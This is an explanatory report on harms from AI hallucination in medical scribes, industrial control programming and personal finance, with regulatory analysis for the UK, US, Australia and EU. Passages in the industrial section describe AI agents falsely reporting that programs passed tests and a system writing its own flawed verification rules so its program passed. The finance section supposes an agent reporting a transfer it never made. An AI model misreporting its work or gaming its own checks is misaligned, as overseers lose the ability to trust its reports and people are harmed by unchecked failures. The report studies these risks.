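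SSLMCs, a group of local committees for family doctors, told practices that any AI scribe that summarised consultations needed at least class I status, the lowest class of medical device. It added that the practice or individual clinician would be liable for using a non-compliant product. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey from November 2025, found 118 scribes on offer to UK clinicians, only nine of which were explicitly advertised as class I devices.

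The MHRA took the opposite position on summaries in its July 2026 guidance, under which scribes are not devices if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for conditions named aloud, and a clinician reviews the result. The MHRA and NHS England confirmed this in a joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). A scribe is still a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it saves notes and orders tests without waiting for a clinician.

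Makers of class I devices generally declare that status themselves, without outside certification, so the change removed less protection than it might seem to. But it also left many scribes outside a reporting rule that covers only devices. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, the maker of a device has a legal duty to tell the MHRA about serious incidents, including events that might have led to death or a serious decline in health.

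Other protections apply to all scribes in the NHS. Suppliers must assess the safety of their products against a national standard, and the organisation using a scribe should keep its own safety case and hazard log. NHS England tells organisations to train staff, audit notes and make sure users approve each output before anyone acts on it. It keeps a register of suppliers, but they certify themselves, and it makes only preliminary checks that their documents are complete.

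NHS England asks buyers to obtain evidence of a product's error rate and define their own measures of accuracy. Its guidance gives 99.9% uptime as an example target but leaves the accuracy target to the buyer. A hospital's contract could therefore set a precise limit on downtime without limiting false statements.

Updates can also change a product's legal status. NHS England expects scribes to gain functions such as ordering medicines, and tells organisations to check whether each new function makes the product a medical device. The joint letter recommends contracts that let buyers audit a product and respond when the supplier changes its AI model. A new model or revised instructions can change the error rate even if the product looks the same.

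The MHRA may soon get stronger powers. An independent commission that it set up published recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission proposes that new AI models start under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation as they prove safe. It also recommends monitoring devices throughout their use and giving the public access to incident reports. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission also wants fines for makers that break the law and closer checks on devices that makers themselves declare class I.

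These are recommendations, and the government and the MHRA promised a formal response. Even if they accept every one, most of the new controls would apply to medical devices, so they would not cover a scribe that only summarises unless the UK also changed its definition of a device or the MHRA changed its interpretation.

### Australia's position on scribes

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), similarly considers a scribe likely to be a device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or tests, monitors or prioritises patients, or generates clinical conclusions. Unless an exemption applies, the supplier must enter such a product in a national register before selling it. Supplying an unregistered therapeutic product is an offence and can lead to serious criminal and civil penalties, according to MinterEllison's *TGA publishes consultation findings*.

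This distinction may be hard to apply in practice. Medical notes usually include an assessment, so a scribe that writes an assessment the doctor never stated has arguably generated a clinical conclusion. The Medical Republic's *How did AI scribes slip through the TGA loophole?* reports that a questioner at a conference raised a broader objection, that a scribe performs a clinical function whenever it selects what is important enough to record. At the time, the TGA was reviewing all 200 or so scribes on the Australian market.

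An AI scribe that leaves out a symptom can mislead the next doctor as badly as one that suggests the wrong diagnosis. Australia's safety commission makes clinicians responsible for reviewing the note, but omissions are hard for them to catch. The Therapeutic Goods Administration's *New information on digital scribes* announces guidance that also covers privacy, safety and reporting obligations.

### Which links of the harm chain the rules act on

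Under the harm formula in the first section, a rule can lower harm by reducing false statements, helping people catch them or limiting how people use the output. Reporting works more slowly, by revealing errors that makers and hospitals can then keep from recurring.

| Measure | Binding? | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Yes, but the FDA's guidance on it is not | Fewer errors in devices; better detection in exempt software |
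| FDA framework for drug applications | No | Fewer errors, through tests matched to the risk |
| California's AB 3030 | Yes | Better detection, by warning patients |
| Texas's SB 1188 | Yes | Better detection, through disclosure and review |
| Illinois's therapy law | Yes | Limited use |
| NHS England's scribe guidance | No, but it includes safety standards that suppliers must meet | Better detection and reporting |
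| UK device law | Yes, but the MHRA's guidance on it is not | Fewer errors and more reporting, for devices only |
| Australian device law | Yes | Limited use, by keeping unregistered devices off the market |

None of these measures sets a general maximum error rate for AI output. The EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, is also binding.

A maximum error rate would be difficult to set. Fox and colleagues' experiment showed that the share of faulty notes depends heavily on what counts as a failure, so a limit of 5% would mean little without an agreed definition and method of counting. A limit on all errors could also penalise a scribe for trivial mistakes while allowing a few dangerous ones. Regulators could avoid some of these problems by testing every scribe on the same recorded consultations and setting a separate limit for serious errors, such as wrong doses or allergies. Makers would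 then have a reason to reduce those errors, whereas the present rules mostly rely on clinicians to find them.

### Why harm is undercounted

An error enters the statistics only if someone notices it, connects it with the AI and reports it to a body that records the connection. As a hypothetical example, suppose false statements in AI-written notes harm 100 patients. Staff or patients discover the false statement in 40 cases, trace it to the AI in 20 and report it in five. An official who sees only those five reports will underestimate the number of patients harmed by a factor of 20.

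The cases described earlier show how the cause of an error can go unrecorded. Rebecca Green's urologist never established the cause of the false claim in her letter. In the London man's case, an incident log that recorded only "human error" would omit the AI's part. Recordings and transcripts would help investigators, and NHS England suggests that buyers ask how long a supplier keeps them.

Reports are also a biased sample, because staff notice absurd errors more readily than plausible ones. A doctor who corrects a draft before signing it may see nothing to report, even though a colleague could later miss the same mistake.

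The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has started looking into AI scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* explains that hospitals are adopting scribes faster than anyone is establishing their safety, and that systems for reporting AI incidents may not be developed enough to reveal new risks. The low number of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence that scribes are safe.

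In August 2026, the US patient safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network so that healthcare providers can report risks related to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The main benefit would come from combining reports. If three hospitals each find that an AI scribe has replaced a skin cream with an antihistamine, each may dismiss it as a single slip, but someone who sees all three reports can warn other users and ask the maker to fix the problem.

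Such a network can't measure how often errors occur, because it doesn't count correct notes or unnoticed errors. More reports next year could mean that AI has become less safe, that more hospitals use it or that staff have become better at spotting its mistakes. Hospitals would need to check random samples of notes against recordings to distinguish between these explanations.

A network for providers will also miss most of the harm from chatbots that people use at home. The English investigation, due to report in summer 2027, has invited patients and families as well as staff to come forward, which could bring in more cases like Green's.

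## Industrial control: the advice to keep language models out of safety decisions

Operational technology (OT) means the computers that run physical equipment, such as power grids, waterworks and chemical plants. A wrong command to a valve takes effect at once, unlike a false statement in a medical record, which can go unnoticed for weeks. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Tests of control programs written by AI support this advice, although there is little evidence from working plants.

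### Controllers and safety systems

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that repeats one program, often many times a second. In each cycle, or scan, it reads its sensors, runs the program and updates its outputs, which might open a valve or start a motor. It also keeps some values from one scan to the next, such as whether a tank's fill pump is already running.

Hazardous processes usually also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. If the pressure in a vessel passes a fixed trip point, the safety system shuts the process down, whatever the PLC is doing. It can protect people from a faulty PLC program only because it doesn't depend on that program.

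Engineers often describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, which arranges them in levels from the equipment on the floor up to the company's offices. The examples of AI use in this table come from CISA and ASD's ACSC, and the last column gives the likely effect of a hallucination at each level.

| Level | What is there | AI uses | Possible effect of a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | Supplying data for AI models | A made-up reading misleads every level above |
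| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads | Equipment moves when it shouldn't |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervisory systems | Predictive models that warn of equipment faults | An operator responds to a fault that doesn't exist, or ignores a real one |
| 3 | Site-wide production and maintenance systems | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators | Staff service the wrong machine or follow bad advice |
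| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents that improve workflows or analyse exported data | A report is wrong, but there is usually time to check it |

Most AI at Levels 0 to 3 is predictive. A predictive model might learn from years of sensor data how a healthy pump vibrates, and flag any change. It can be wrong, but it doesn't generate convincing text that cites a manual. Language models are typically found at Levels 4 and 5.

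However, a model's level is only a rough guide to its risk. An engineer can ask a chatbot on an office computer to write a PLC program, then load that program into a controller at Level 1. Equipment makers are also building AI into their devices, and the agencies expect some of this AI to help engineer and modify the controls.

### The safeguards, applied to a wrong pressure limit

The agencies urge caution because language models can hallucinate and it is hard to find out why a model gave a particular answer. Developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. AI may also be too slow for equipment that needs a response within a strict time limit. The agencies therefore tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

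They do see good uses for AI. In their fictional example, a company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%. The risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early, which wastes money but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

A wrong pressure limit is more dangerous. Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel rated for 10 bar that normally runs at 6. The PLC closes the feed valve at 7.5 bar, the safety system shuts the process down at 9, and a mechanical relief valve opens at 10. Before the plant starts making a new product, an engineer asks an AI assistant what the PLC's pressure limit should be. The assistant answers 12 bar and cites a real manual, but the figure is for a larger vessel.

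The agencies' safeguards would affect this error in different ways:

| Safeguard | How it helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The plant pushes data out and allows no inbound access | The assistant sees copies of the readings but can't change the PLC | The engineer can type in 12 bar by hand |
| Human intervention point | A second engineer has to approve the change and may compare it with the vessel's rating | That engineer may trust the citation |
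| Safe operating limits | Software rejects any PLC limit above 8 bar | A wrong limit below 8 bar gets through |
| Independent sensors | A separate gauge shows the pressure climbing past 7.5 bar | Someone still has to notice and act |
| Logs | Staff can trace the figure to the assistant and look for the same error elsewhere | The log doesn't prevent the first error |
| Fallback to ordinary automation | The PLC returns to its old limit of 7.5 bar | Someone or something has to detect the problem first |
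| Vendor disclosure | The plant knows that the product contains a language model and how to switch it off | The vendor may not know about this error |

The fixed limit of 8 bar is the most reliable of these safeguards against the 12-bar answer, because it works even if nobody suspects the answer is wrong. The approval step is less reliable, because an engineer who sees a genuine manual cited may miss the error, as the emergency doctors missed many of the AI's errors. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or a machine's vibration. They also warn that if AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators know about it.

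If all of these safeguards fail, the safety system still shuts the process down at 9 bar. The plant loses some production, but the vessel is safe. The outcome could be much worse if the engineer also asks the assistant for the safety system's trip point and enters its answer of 13 bar. Only the relief valve would then protect the vessel from rupture. The agencies want to keep language models out of this kind of safety decision.

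### Objections to the guidance

The guidance is voluntary. According to its disclaimer, it imposes no requirements and doesn't override existing law, so a plant doesn't break any rule just by ignoring it.

Early press coverage contained little criticism. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* quotes Marcus Fowler, who runs Darktrace's US government business. Fowler welcomed the caution about language models and the emphasis on detecting unusual behaviour. But his praise is not independent, because Darktrace sells security software and is listed as a contributor to the guidance.

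One substantial objection is that the line between advising and deciding is blurred. The agencies accept AI recommendations to operators at Level 3, but an operator with two minutes to respond to an alarm may simply follow the recommendation, in which case the AI has in effect made the decision.

The guidance also sets no general limit on error rates. The agencies tell operators to choose their own performance thresholds, below which a plant should return to non-AI systems. They acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly address office computing, and that nobody yet knows whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. They focus on AI that runs alongside a plant and say much less about engineers who use a language model to write a PLC program and then disconnect the model, although the program may run for years.

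A critic could also argue that the advice is too cautious. During an emergency, hundreds of alarms can sound at once, and a language model might help operators find the cause. A plant could get some of this benefit safely by letting a model request a shutdown but never delay or cancel one. The safety system would still work if the model failed. However, the model could still raise false alarms, which distract operators, or trigger needless shutdowns, which are expensive and sometimes hazardous.

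### Why a 1% error rate doesn't meet the safety standard

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). A higher level demands a lower chance of failure, and the level a plant needs depends on how likely and how serious an accident would be without protection. The standard uses one measure for equipment that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shut-off, and another for equipment that works often or continuously:

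| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A model that is wrong 1% of the time would fall far short of every safety integrity level (SIL) in continuous use, although its error rate appears to be on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. If it made one safety decision a minute and 1% of these were dangerously wrong, it would fail 0.6 times an hour, which is 60,000 times the maximum rate allowed for SIL 1.

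Even for an emergency shut-off, the comparison is misleading, because the figures in the table suit random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Engineers can test thousands of identical relays to estimate how often that type fails. IEC 61508 treats mistakes in design and software as systematic failures, because they recur whenever the conditions that trigger them recur. For software, the standard relies mainly on strict methods of specification, review and testing, which become more demanding at higher levels.

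A language model's errors are largely systematic too, despite the randomness in its output. A model that answers 990 routine questions correctly and 10 emergency questions incorrectly has an error rate of 1%, but it fails every time the plant needs the safety system. This pattern is plausible because emergencies are rare in training data. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture when collecting data to train AI for industrial use.

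Adding a second copy of the model doesn't solve the problem. If two sensors each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together only 0.01% of the time. But two copies of a model have the same training, so a question that misleads one will probably mislead the other.

The vessel example shows how much this matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers ask the assistant 200 questions a year about pressure limits and that 1% of the answers are dangerously wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of those two errors, and half of the rest lead to excess pressure. That gives 0.1 dangerous events a year, or one every ten years. The chance of an accident then depends on what guards the vessel:

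| What decides whether to shut down | Chance of failing in such an event | Average time between failures to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| A separate safety system | 0.1% | 10,000 years |
| A model whose errors are independent of the assistant's | 1% | 1,000 years |
| A model with the same false belief about the vessel | 100% | 10 years |

The third case is the worst because the model that caused the event also fails to flag it as a problem. An update to the model can make earlier test results unreliable. An engineer who enters "1%" into a safety calculation, as they would for a relay, would miss all of these problems.

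### Controller programs written by language models

Language models can turn a plain-language description into a PLC program in minutes. They usually write Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal. Few public examples of it are available for training, and each manufacturer has its own dialect, so models are less proficient in it than in popular languages such as Python.

*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts code as hallucinated if it refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a missing library, function or parameter. A misplaced semicolon is an ordinary syntax error, not a hallucination. In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues describe an error that comes close to this definition of hallucination. Their model declared a storage position as a "TUPLE", a data type found in other languages, and corrected it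 to an array after automatic checks.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPLC*, found that models often called functions that the controller didn't support. On a set of Siemens tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.88 errors per program involving undefined names, which can include undeclared variables as well as invented functions. The average fell to 0.77 when the researchers supplied the manufacturer's function descriptions and working examples, and sent compiler errors back to the model.

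These inventions are easy to catch because a compiler, which translates a program into a form the controller can run, rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist. A program that compiles can still do the wrong thing, and that kind of error is much harder to find.

Early success rates mostly measured whether programs compiled. Fakih and colleagues' main result was a rise in the success rate from 47% to 72%, which was mainly the share of 40 test programs that compiled. They also used formal verification, in which software checks mathematically whether a program can break a stated rule, and ran a verified program on a miniature factory.

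Later work measured behaviour more directly. *Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) divided the task among AI agents that planned, wrote and verified each program. Two groups published benchmarks in October 2026. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared each program's outputs with a correct program's after every scan, and *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected the programs to a simulated plant.

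| Study | Passed the first check | Behaved correctly | Test of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 100% compiled | 61% | Formal verification on 23 tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | 93% compiled | 49% of 71 programs that compiled | Every test case for the task |
| Chen and colleagues | 84% compiled | 72% | Correct outputs after every scan on 301 tasks |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.5 only | 98% passed a basic format and connection check | 84% on easy tasks, 25% on hard ones | Completing the job in a simulated plant |

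The tasks differ too much for the percentages to show progress over time. Yang and colleagues quote the figures for Liu's system from the original paper. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) gives the verification result as 68% of the easy tasks and about 42% of the medium ones. In every row, far more programs pass the first check than the hardest test of behaviour.

One failure from Chen and colleagues shows how a bad program can look correct. GPT-4o was asked to write a program to shift four on-off values along a row, so that each position takes the old value of the one before it. The program updated the positions in the wrong order, and the new value spread to all four at once. The outputs were wrong for two scans before a reset cleared them, and the final outputs were right. If each value controlled a valve, three valves could have closed too early.

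A test that checked only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs in one part of the study. Common causes of the faults included wrong updates to outputs, faulty arithmetic and bad timing. Models also did worse as programs got longer, passing 87% of the tasks whose reference solution had 20 lines or fewer but 49% of those with more than 80. Real plant programs can be much longer than 80 lines.

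The simulated plant also showed that a program may send the right commands in the right order but fail to check that the equipment has responded. Kim and colleagues describe a program that tells a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the part.

The hard tasks involved separate jobs that shared equipment. On the hard tasks that involved controlling movement, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the runs, for example by moving something when it should have stayed still. A program could finish its job and still break a safety rule, so a factory that counted only finished jobs would overestimate how safe the programs were.

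Verification helps less if the model also writes the rules. In one of Kim's tests, a version of Liu's system had to place a part on a receiver. Its program would not let go of the part until the receiver confirmed having it, so the program waited forever. The system had written the same mistake into the rules for checking the program, so the program passed. This is the same problem as with the two identical models, and it suggests that someone other than the model should write the safety rules.

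*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses another kind of hallucination, in which an AI agent falsely reports having done something. When an agent reports that a program has passed a test, the system checks a log for that test, and any change to the program cancels the earlier results. Across seven models, an average of 72.6% of the system's programs passed formal verification. However, a program needed to satisfy only 80% of the required properties to pass, so a "verified" program could still break a safety rule.

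When Chen and colleagues rebuilt this system with GPT-4o, its own checks accepted 75 programs, but six of these (8%) failed the benchmark. The rebuilt version may perform differently from the original.

Several members of Tu's team work for the robot maker KUKA or the appliance company Midea. The team reports that the system cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in KUKA's internal projects. KUKA has an interest in that result, but a saving that large would explain why manufacturers want these tools despite the errors. A fair safety comparison would give human programmers the same tasks and review. Neither of the October benchmarks included GPT-6 Astra or other equally new models, which may do better.

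### What the lack of known accidents shows

The December guidance mentions no plant accident caused by a hallucination, and there doesn't appear to be a well-documented public case. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* warns that an uncontrolled action by a model could damage equipment and stop production.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that language models are safe in plants. They are mostly used at the business levels, where they have few chances to cause a physical accident. The lack of cases may therefore be due more to the separation between offices and equipment than to the reliability of the models.

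As in medicine, investigators may miss the AI's part in an accident. If they find a bad line in a PLC program, they may record a programming error without learning that a chatbot wrote the line. Plants may not disclose near misses, such as a wrong limit that an engineer caught, because they don't have to report them or don't want to reveal weaknesses.

To show with 95% confidence that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 emergencies, a plant would need about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. Many safety systems act less than once a year, so a clean record would have to be very long to prove much. This is one reason safety engineers examine the design and test it in simulation instead of waiting for accidents.

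### Binding rules for plants, grids and machines

Unlike the guidance, many industrial safety rules are binding. Most predate language models and don't mention them, but the rules still apply because they cover the whole plant or machine. IEC 61508 is voluntary unless a law, licence or contract requires it.

**Chemical plants.** In the United States, the workplace safety agency OSHA enforces a process safety rule at sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Employers must document safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. Before changing the process or its equipment, they must record the technical basis for the change and consider its effect on safety. An engineer who entered the assistant's 12-bar limit without this review would probably break the rule, even if nothing went wrong. A chatbot's answer would be a poor technical basis, but the rule doesn't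 prohibit a reviewer from accepting it.

**Nuclear plants.** The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design criteria have long required a reactor's protection system to keep working after any single failure, to fail into a safe state, and to be separate enough from the ordinary controls that a fault in them leaves the protection intact. The criteria don't ban language models by name, but a company that wanted to put one in a protection system would have to prove its reliability to the regulator, and the problems with the 1% figure would make that very difficult. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, so the criteria may have changed.

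The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for large power systems, and violations can lead to heavy fines. Its cyber security standards require grid companies to control electronic access to important systems and authorise changes to their software, so a company would have to account for any connection between those systems and a language model. These standards do little about false advice from a chatbot outside the protected network. Separate NERC standards require certified human operators in control rooms, who remain responsible for what they do with such advice.

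The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a component that keeps learning after installation. It is less clear whether it covers a language model that stops learning before the machine goes on sale, even though such a model can hallucinate just as easily. The EU's AI Act, covered in a later section, adds duties for AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure.

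## Finance: wrong answers to savers and errors in client work

Savers ask chatbots about pensions, tax and debt, and finance professionals use language models to prepare work for clients. A false answer can cost people money in either case. A British client who loses money through bad advice from a licensed firm can claim compensation, but a saver who got the same advice from ChatGPT probably can't. There is good evidence that models make mistakes in both settings, but much less evidence of how much money people have lost as a result.

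### Saturn's test of British money questions

In September 2026 Saturn, a London company that sells AI software to financial advice firms, published *Artificial Authority*, a test of 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. The testers put each question to each model five times, because answers vary, and marked more than 10,000 responses, as Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. The models failed 57% of the time, excluding one that had been retired.

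The models failed 46% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed only general financial knowledge and no calculation, and 88% of the time on the hardest, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning switched on, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% on hard questions. Free models failed more often than paid ones (63% against 49%), so people who can't afford a subscription, let alone an adviser, got worse answers.

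To pass a question, an answer had to contain every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, so these results don't mean that chatbots tell savers falsehoods more often than not. In an invented example, a model that gets each required point right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a question with eight required points 43% of the time ($0.9^8$) and one with 20 required points 12% of the time. These happen to be the average pass rates in Saturn's test for all questions and for hard questions. Some of the gap between easy and hard questions may therefore exist because hard questions have more required points.

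The strict standard is defensible, since a saver who never hears about a tax deadline can lose as much as one who hears the wrong date. But it mixes omissions with hallucinations. Randall gives the share of failures in four categories, from which the share of all answers follows:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in a way no other category covers | 37.1% | 21.1% |
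| Missing a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else, probably including wrong calculations and missing warnings | 36.1% | 20.6% |

If Saturn put each failure in only one category, more than half of the failures were omissions, and about 3.5% of all answers failed because the model invented a rule. Some answers in the last row must also have contained false statements, such as a wrong tax bill, so the share of answers that failed because of a hallucination is between 3.5% and 24%. Even 3.5% is high for a service that people use to plan their retirement.

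The headline figures also have no human benchmark. An adviser answering from memory might forget one of eight points too, and a saver with only a search engine might miss several. Newer models generally did better than older ones, according to 金融界's *AI理财答错57%！最强模型也没过关* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Financial Times* report on the test, so the averages are likely to become outdated soon.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. It serves more than 750 advice firms, and in July it was promoting a new AI "operating system" for them, due to launch in the same month as the test, according to Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026). Saturn gains if savers lose faith in general chatbots and go to its customers instead, or if the regulator restricts those chatbots, as its chief executive, Amal Jolly, has called for. Saturn chose the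 questions and the marking criteria, so the percentages need independent replication before anyone relies on them. The individual errors are stronger evidence, because anyone can check a chatbot's answer against the published tax rules.

### How a wrong pension rule turns into a tax charge

One of the most costly errors came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a free model that failed 82% of the time. Its mistake about pension tax could have left a saver with a £17,500 charge from HMRC, the UK tax authority, according to Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*. The question came from a tester, so nobody paid the charge.

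A small mistake about the annual allowance can produce a charge on this scale, though Saturn's example may have involved a different rule. The allowance is generally the most a person can pay into pensions each tax year with tax relief. It has been £60,000 since April 2023, but people with high incomes can have a lower one. Savers can also use any unused allowance from the previous three tax years.

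Suppose a saver has used her full allowance in each of the last three years but left £25,000 unused the year before that. She asks a chatbot how much she can pay in, and it tells her that unused allowance lasts for five years.

| | Under the real rule | According to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| This year's allowance | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Unused allowance she can add | £0 | £25,000 |
| Most she can pay in without a charge | £60,000 | £85,000 |

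She pays in £85,000. HMRC taxes the extra £25,000 as income, and if the 40% rate applies to all of it, the charge is £10,000. The chatbot got the allowance right and described a real rule, so a quick search for "pension carry forward" would seem to confirm its answer. She would have to check the number of years to find the mistake, and she may not learn of it until she fills in her tax return.

Her eventual loss is smaller than the charge, because the £25,000 is still in her pension and the charge mainly takes back tax relief she should not have had. But she will generally pay tax again on most of that money when she withdraws it. In its publicity, Saturn calls its £17,500 example a "loss", which would be an overstatement if that was the same kind of charge.

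People also exceed the pensions annual allowance without AI. In the 2024/25 tax year, 30,440 people reported contributions above their allowance, 22% more than the year before, according to International Adviser's *Pensions annual allowance breaches jump 22%*. The excess totalled £672 million, or about £22,000 per person. A financial planner quoted in the article suggests that the lower allowance for high earners caught many of them by surprise. The figures record the excess but not where savers got the idea, so they would not show whether chatbots caused some of these breaches.

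### What happens when savers follow the advice

The other errors that Saturn publicised include two hallucinations. Claude invented a rule that graduates can stop repaying a student loan if they move abroad, and a graduate who believed it could have ended up with higher monthly repayments. A Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score. Models also advised people in debt to clear their most expensive loans before paying rent or council tax, which was mainly bad judgement. Paying off the debt with the highest interest rate first saves the most interest, but a tenant who falls behind on rent can be evicted.

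According to 金融界, Sarah Coles of the investment company AJ Bell says some advisers have had clients ask whether acting on odd suggestions from AI had done any damage. Coles still sees a use for AI in budgeting and basic research, where people can check and correct the result. This division is sensible because a saver can revise a wrong budget next month, but it may be impossible to undo a pension payment or a missed tax deadline.

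*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study commissioned by the UK's financial regulator, reports that debt advisers have also seen people who received incorrect information from general chatbots before asking for help. The advisers then had to persuade them to return to a safer plan. Mills links this to the continued influence effect, in which a false belief keeps shaping a person's decisions after it has been corrected. The advisers don't sell chatbots, but they do compete with them for clients. Their accounts show that savers sometimes act on bad answers, but not how often.

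Estimates of how many people are exposed vary with the question asked. Research for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 16% of UK consumers used AI for personal finance in 2026, mainly to explain or compare information. Use was higher for investing, debt and tax planning, where mistakes are expensive. Randall reports that the accounting firm EY found 49% of its respondents had used AI to help with saving or investing in the previous six months. The FCA's figure is the better guide to the UK because it comes from a nationally representative survey of 5,026 adults.

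AI agents could turn errors into losses more directly. The US investment platforms Robinhood and Public already let customers connect their own agents, which can trade according to set criteria. In the FCA's survey, 20% of adults said they would probably or definitely use an agent that acted by itself within preset goals. In the harm formula from the first section, a saver who reads an answer may ignore it, but an agent that trades on its own conclusions gives the saver no chance to do so. Agents may also report actions that they haven't completed. Suppose an agent reports on 4 April that it has moved £20,000 into an ISA, a tax-free savings account, but the transfer has failed. The tax year ends the next day, and the saver can't carry the unused allowance forward.

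### Who has to compensate a saver

In the UK, a firm needs the FCA's authorisation to carry out certain financial activities as a business. The Treasury sets the boundary around those activities, called the regulatory perimeter, and the FCA can recommend changes.

Explaining how an investment fund works is generally guidance, which firms can give without authorisation. Telling a particular person to put £30,000 into a particular fund is advice, because it is a personal recommendation based on that person's circumstances. A firm that gives such advice must make sure it is suitable and, under rules known as the Consumer Duty, must also act to deliver good outcomes for its customers. If the advice breaks the rules and the client loses money, the client can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. A separate compensation scheme can pay, within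 limits, if the firm has gone bust.

A general chatbot can produce the same personal recommendation, word for word, without these protections:

| Source of the recommendation | Position under FCA rules | What the saver can do about a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed adviser | Inside the perimeter | Complain to the firm, then to the ombudsman |
| Licensed adviser who used AI to draft it | Inside, and the firm remains responsible for AI from outside suppliers | The same |
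| AI tool built to give financial advice | Probably inside | The same, if the provider is authorised |
| General chatbot, such as ChatGPT | Outside, according to the FCA | No formal route under financial rules, though consumer law may sometimes help |

Only 40% of people in the FCA's survey correctly answered that they would have no formal route to recourse over investment advice from a general AI tool. In another FCA survey, of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Someone who expects compensation has less reason to check an answer before acting on it.

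The European Union also regulates investment advice as an activity. Its markets authority, ESMA, said in 2025 that no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give it, according to Euronews (2025). Euronews also cites a survey by the trading platform eToro of 11,000 retail investors in 13 countries, in which nearly one in five already used such tools to choose or adjust their investments.

### The Mills Review and the regulator's response

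The FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. He published his review on 6 July 2026, after 140 written submissions. Members of parliament had criticised the regulators before the review came out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

Mills doesn't regard chatbots mainly as a threat. Only 9% of UK adults take traditional regulated advice, and savers keep £300 billion in accounts that pay little interest. A tool that prompted people to move this money could help far more people than the advice industry does. For many savers, as for patients without a doctor, the fair comparison is between a chatbot and no advice. Saturn's test can't make that comparison because it didn't measure what people would have done without AI.

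But Mills found that general chatbots could increasingly shape financial decisions from outside the regulatory perimeter. Licensed firms also complained that they are not allowed to offer the personal help that chatbots give. A new regime called targeted support lets authorised firms make suggestions for groups of similar customers, such as people saving too little for retirement. ChatGPT can respond to one person's salary, debts and plans, with no equivalent duty to get the answer right.

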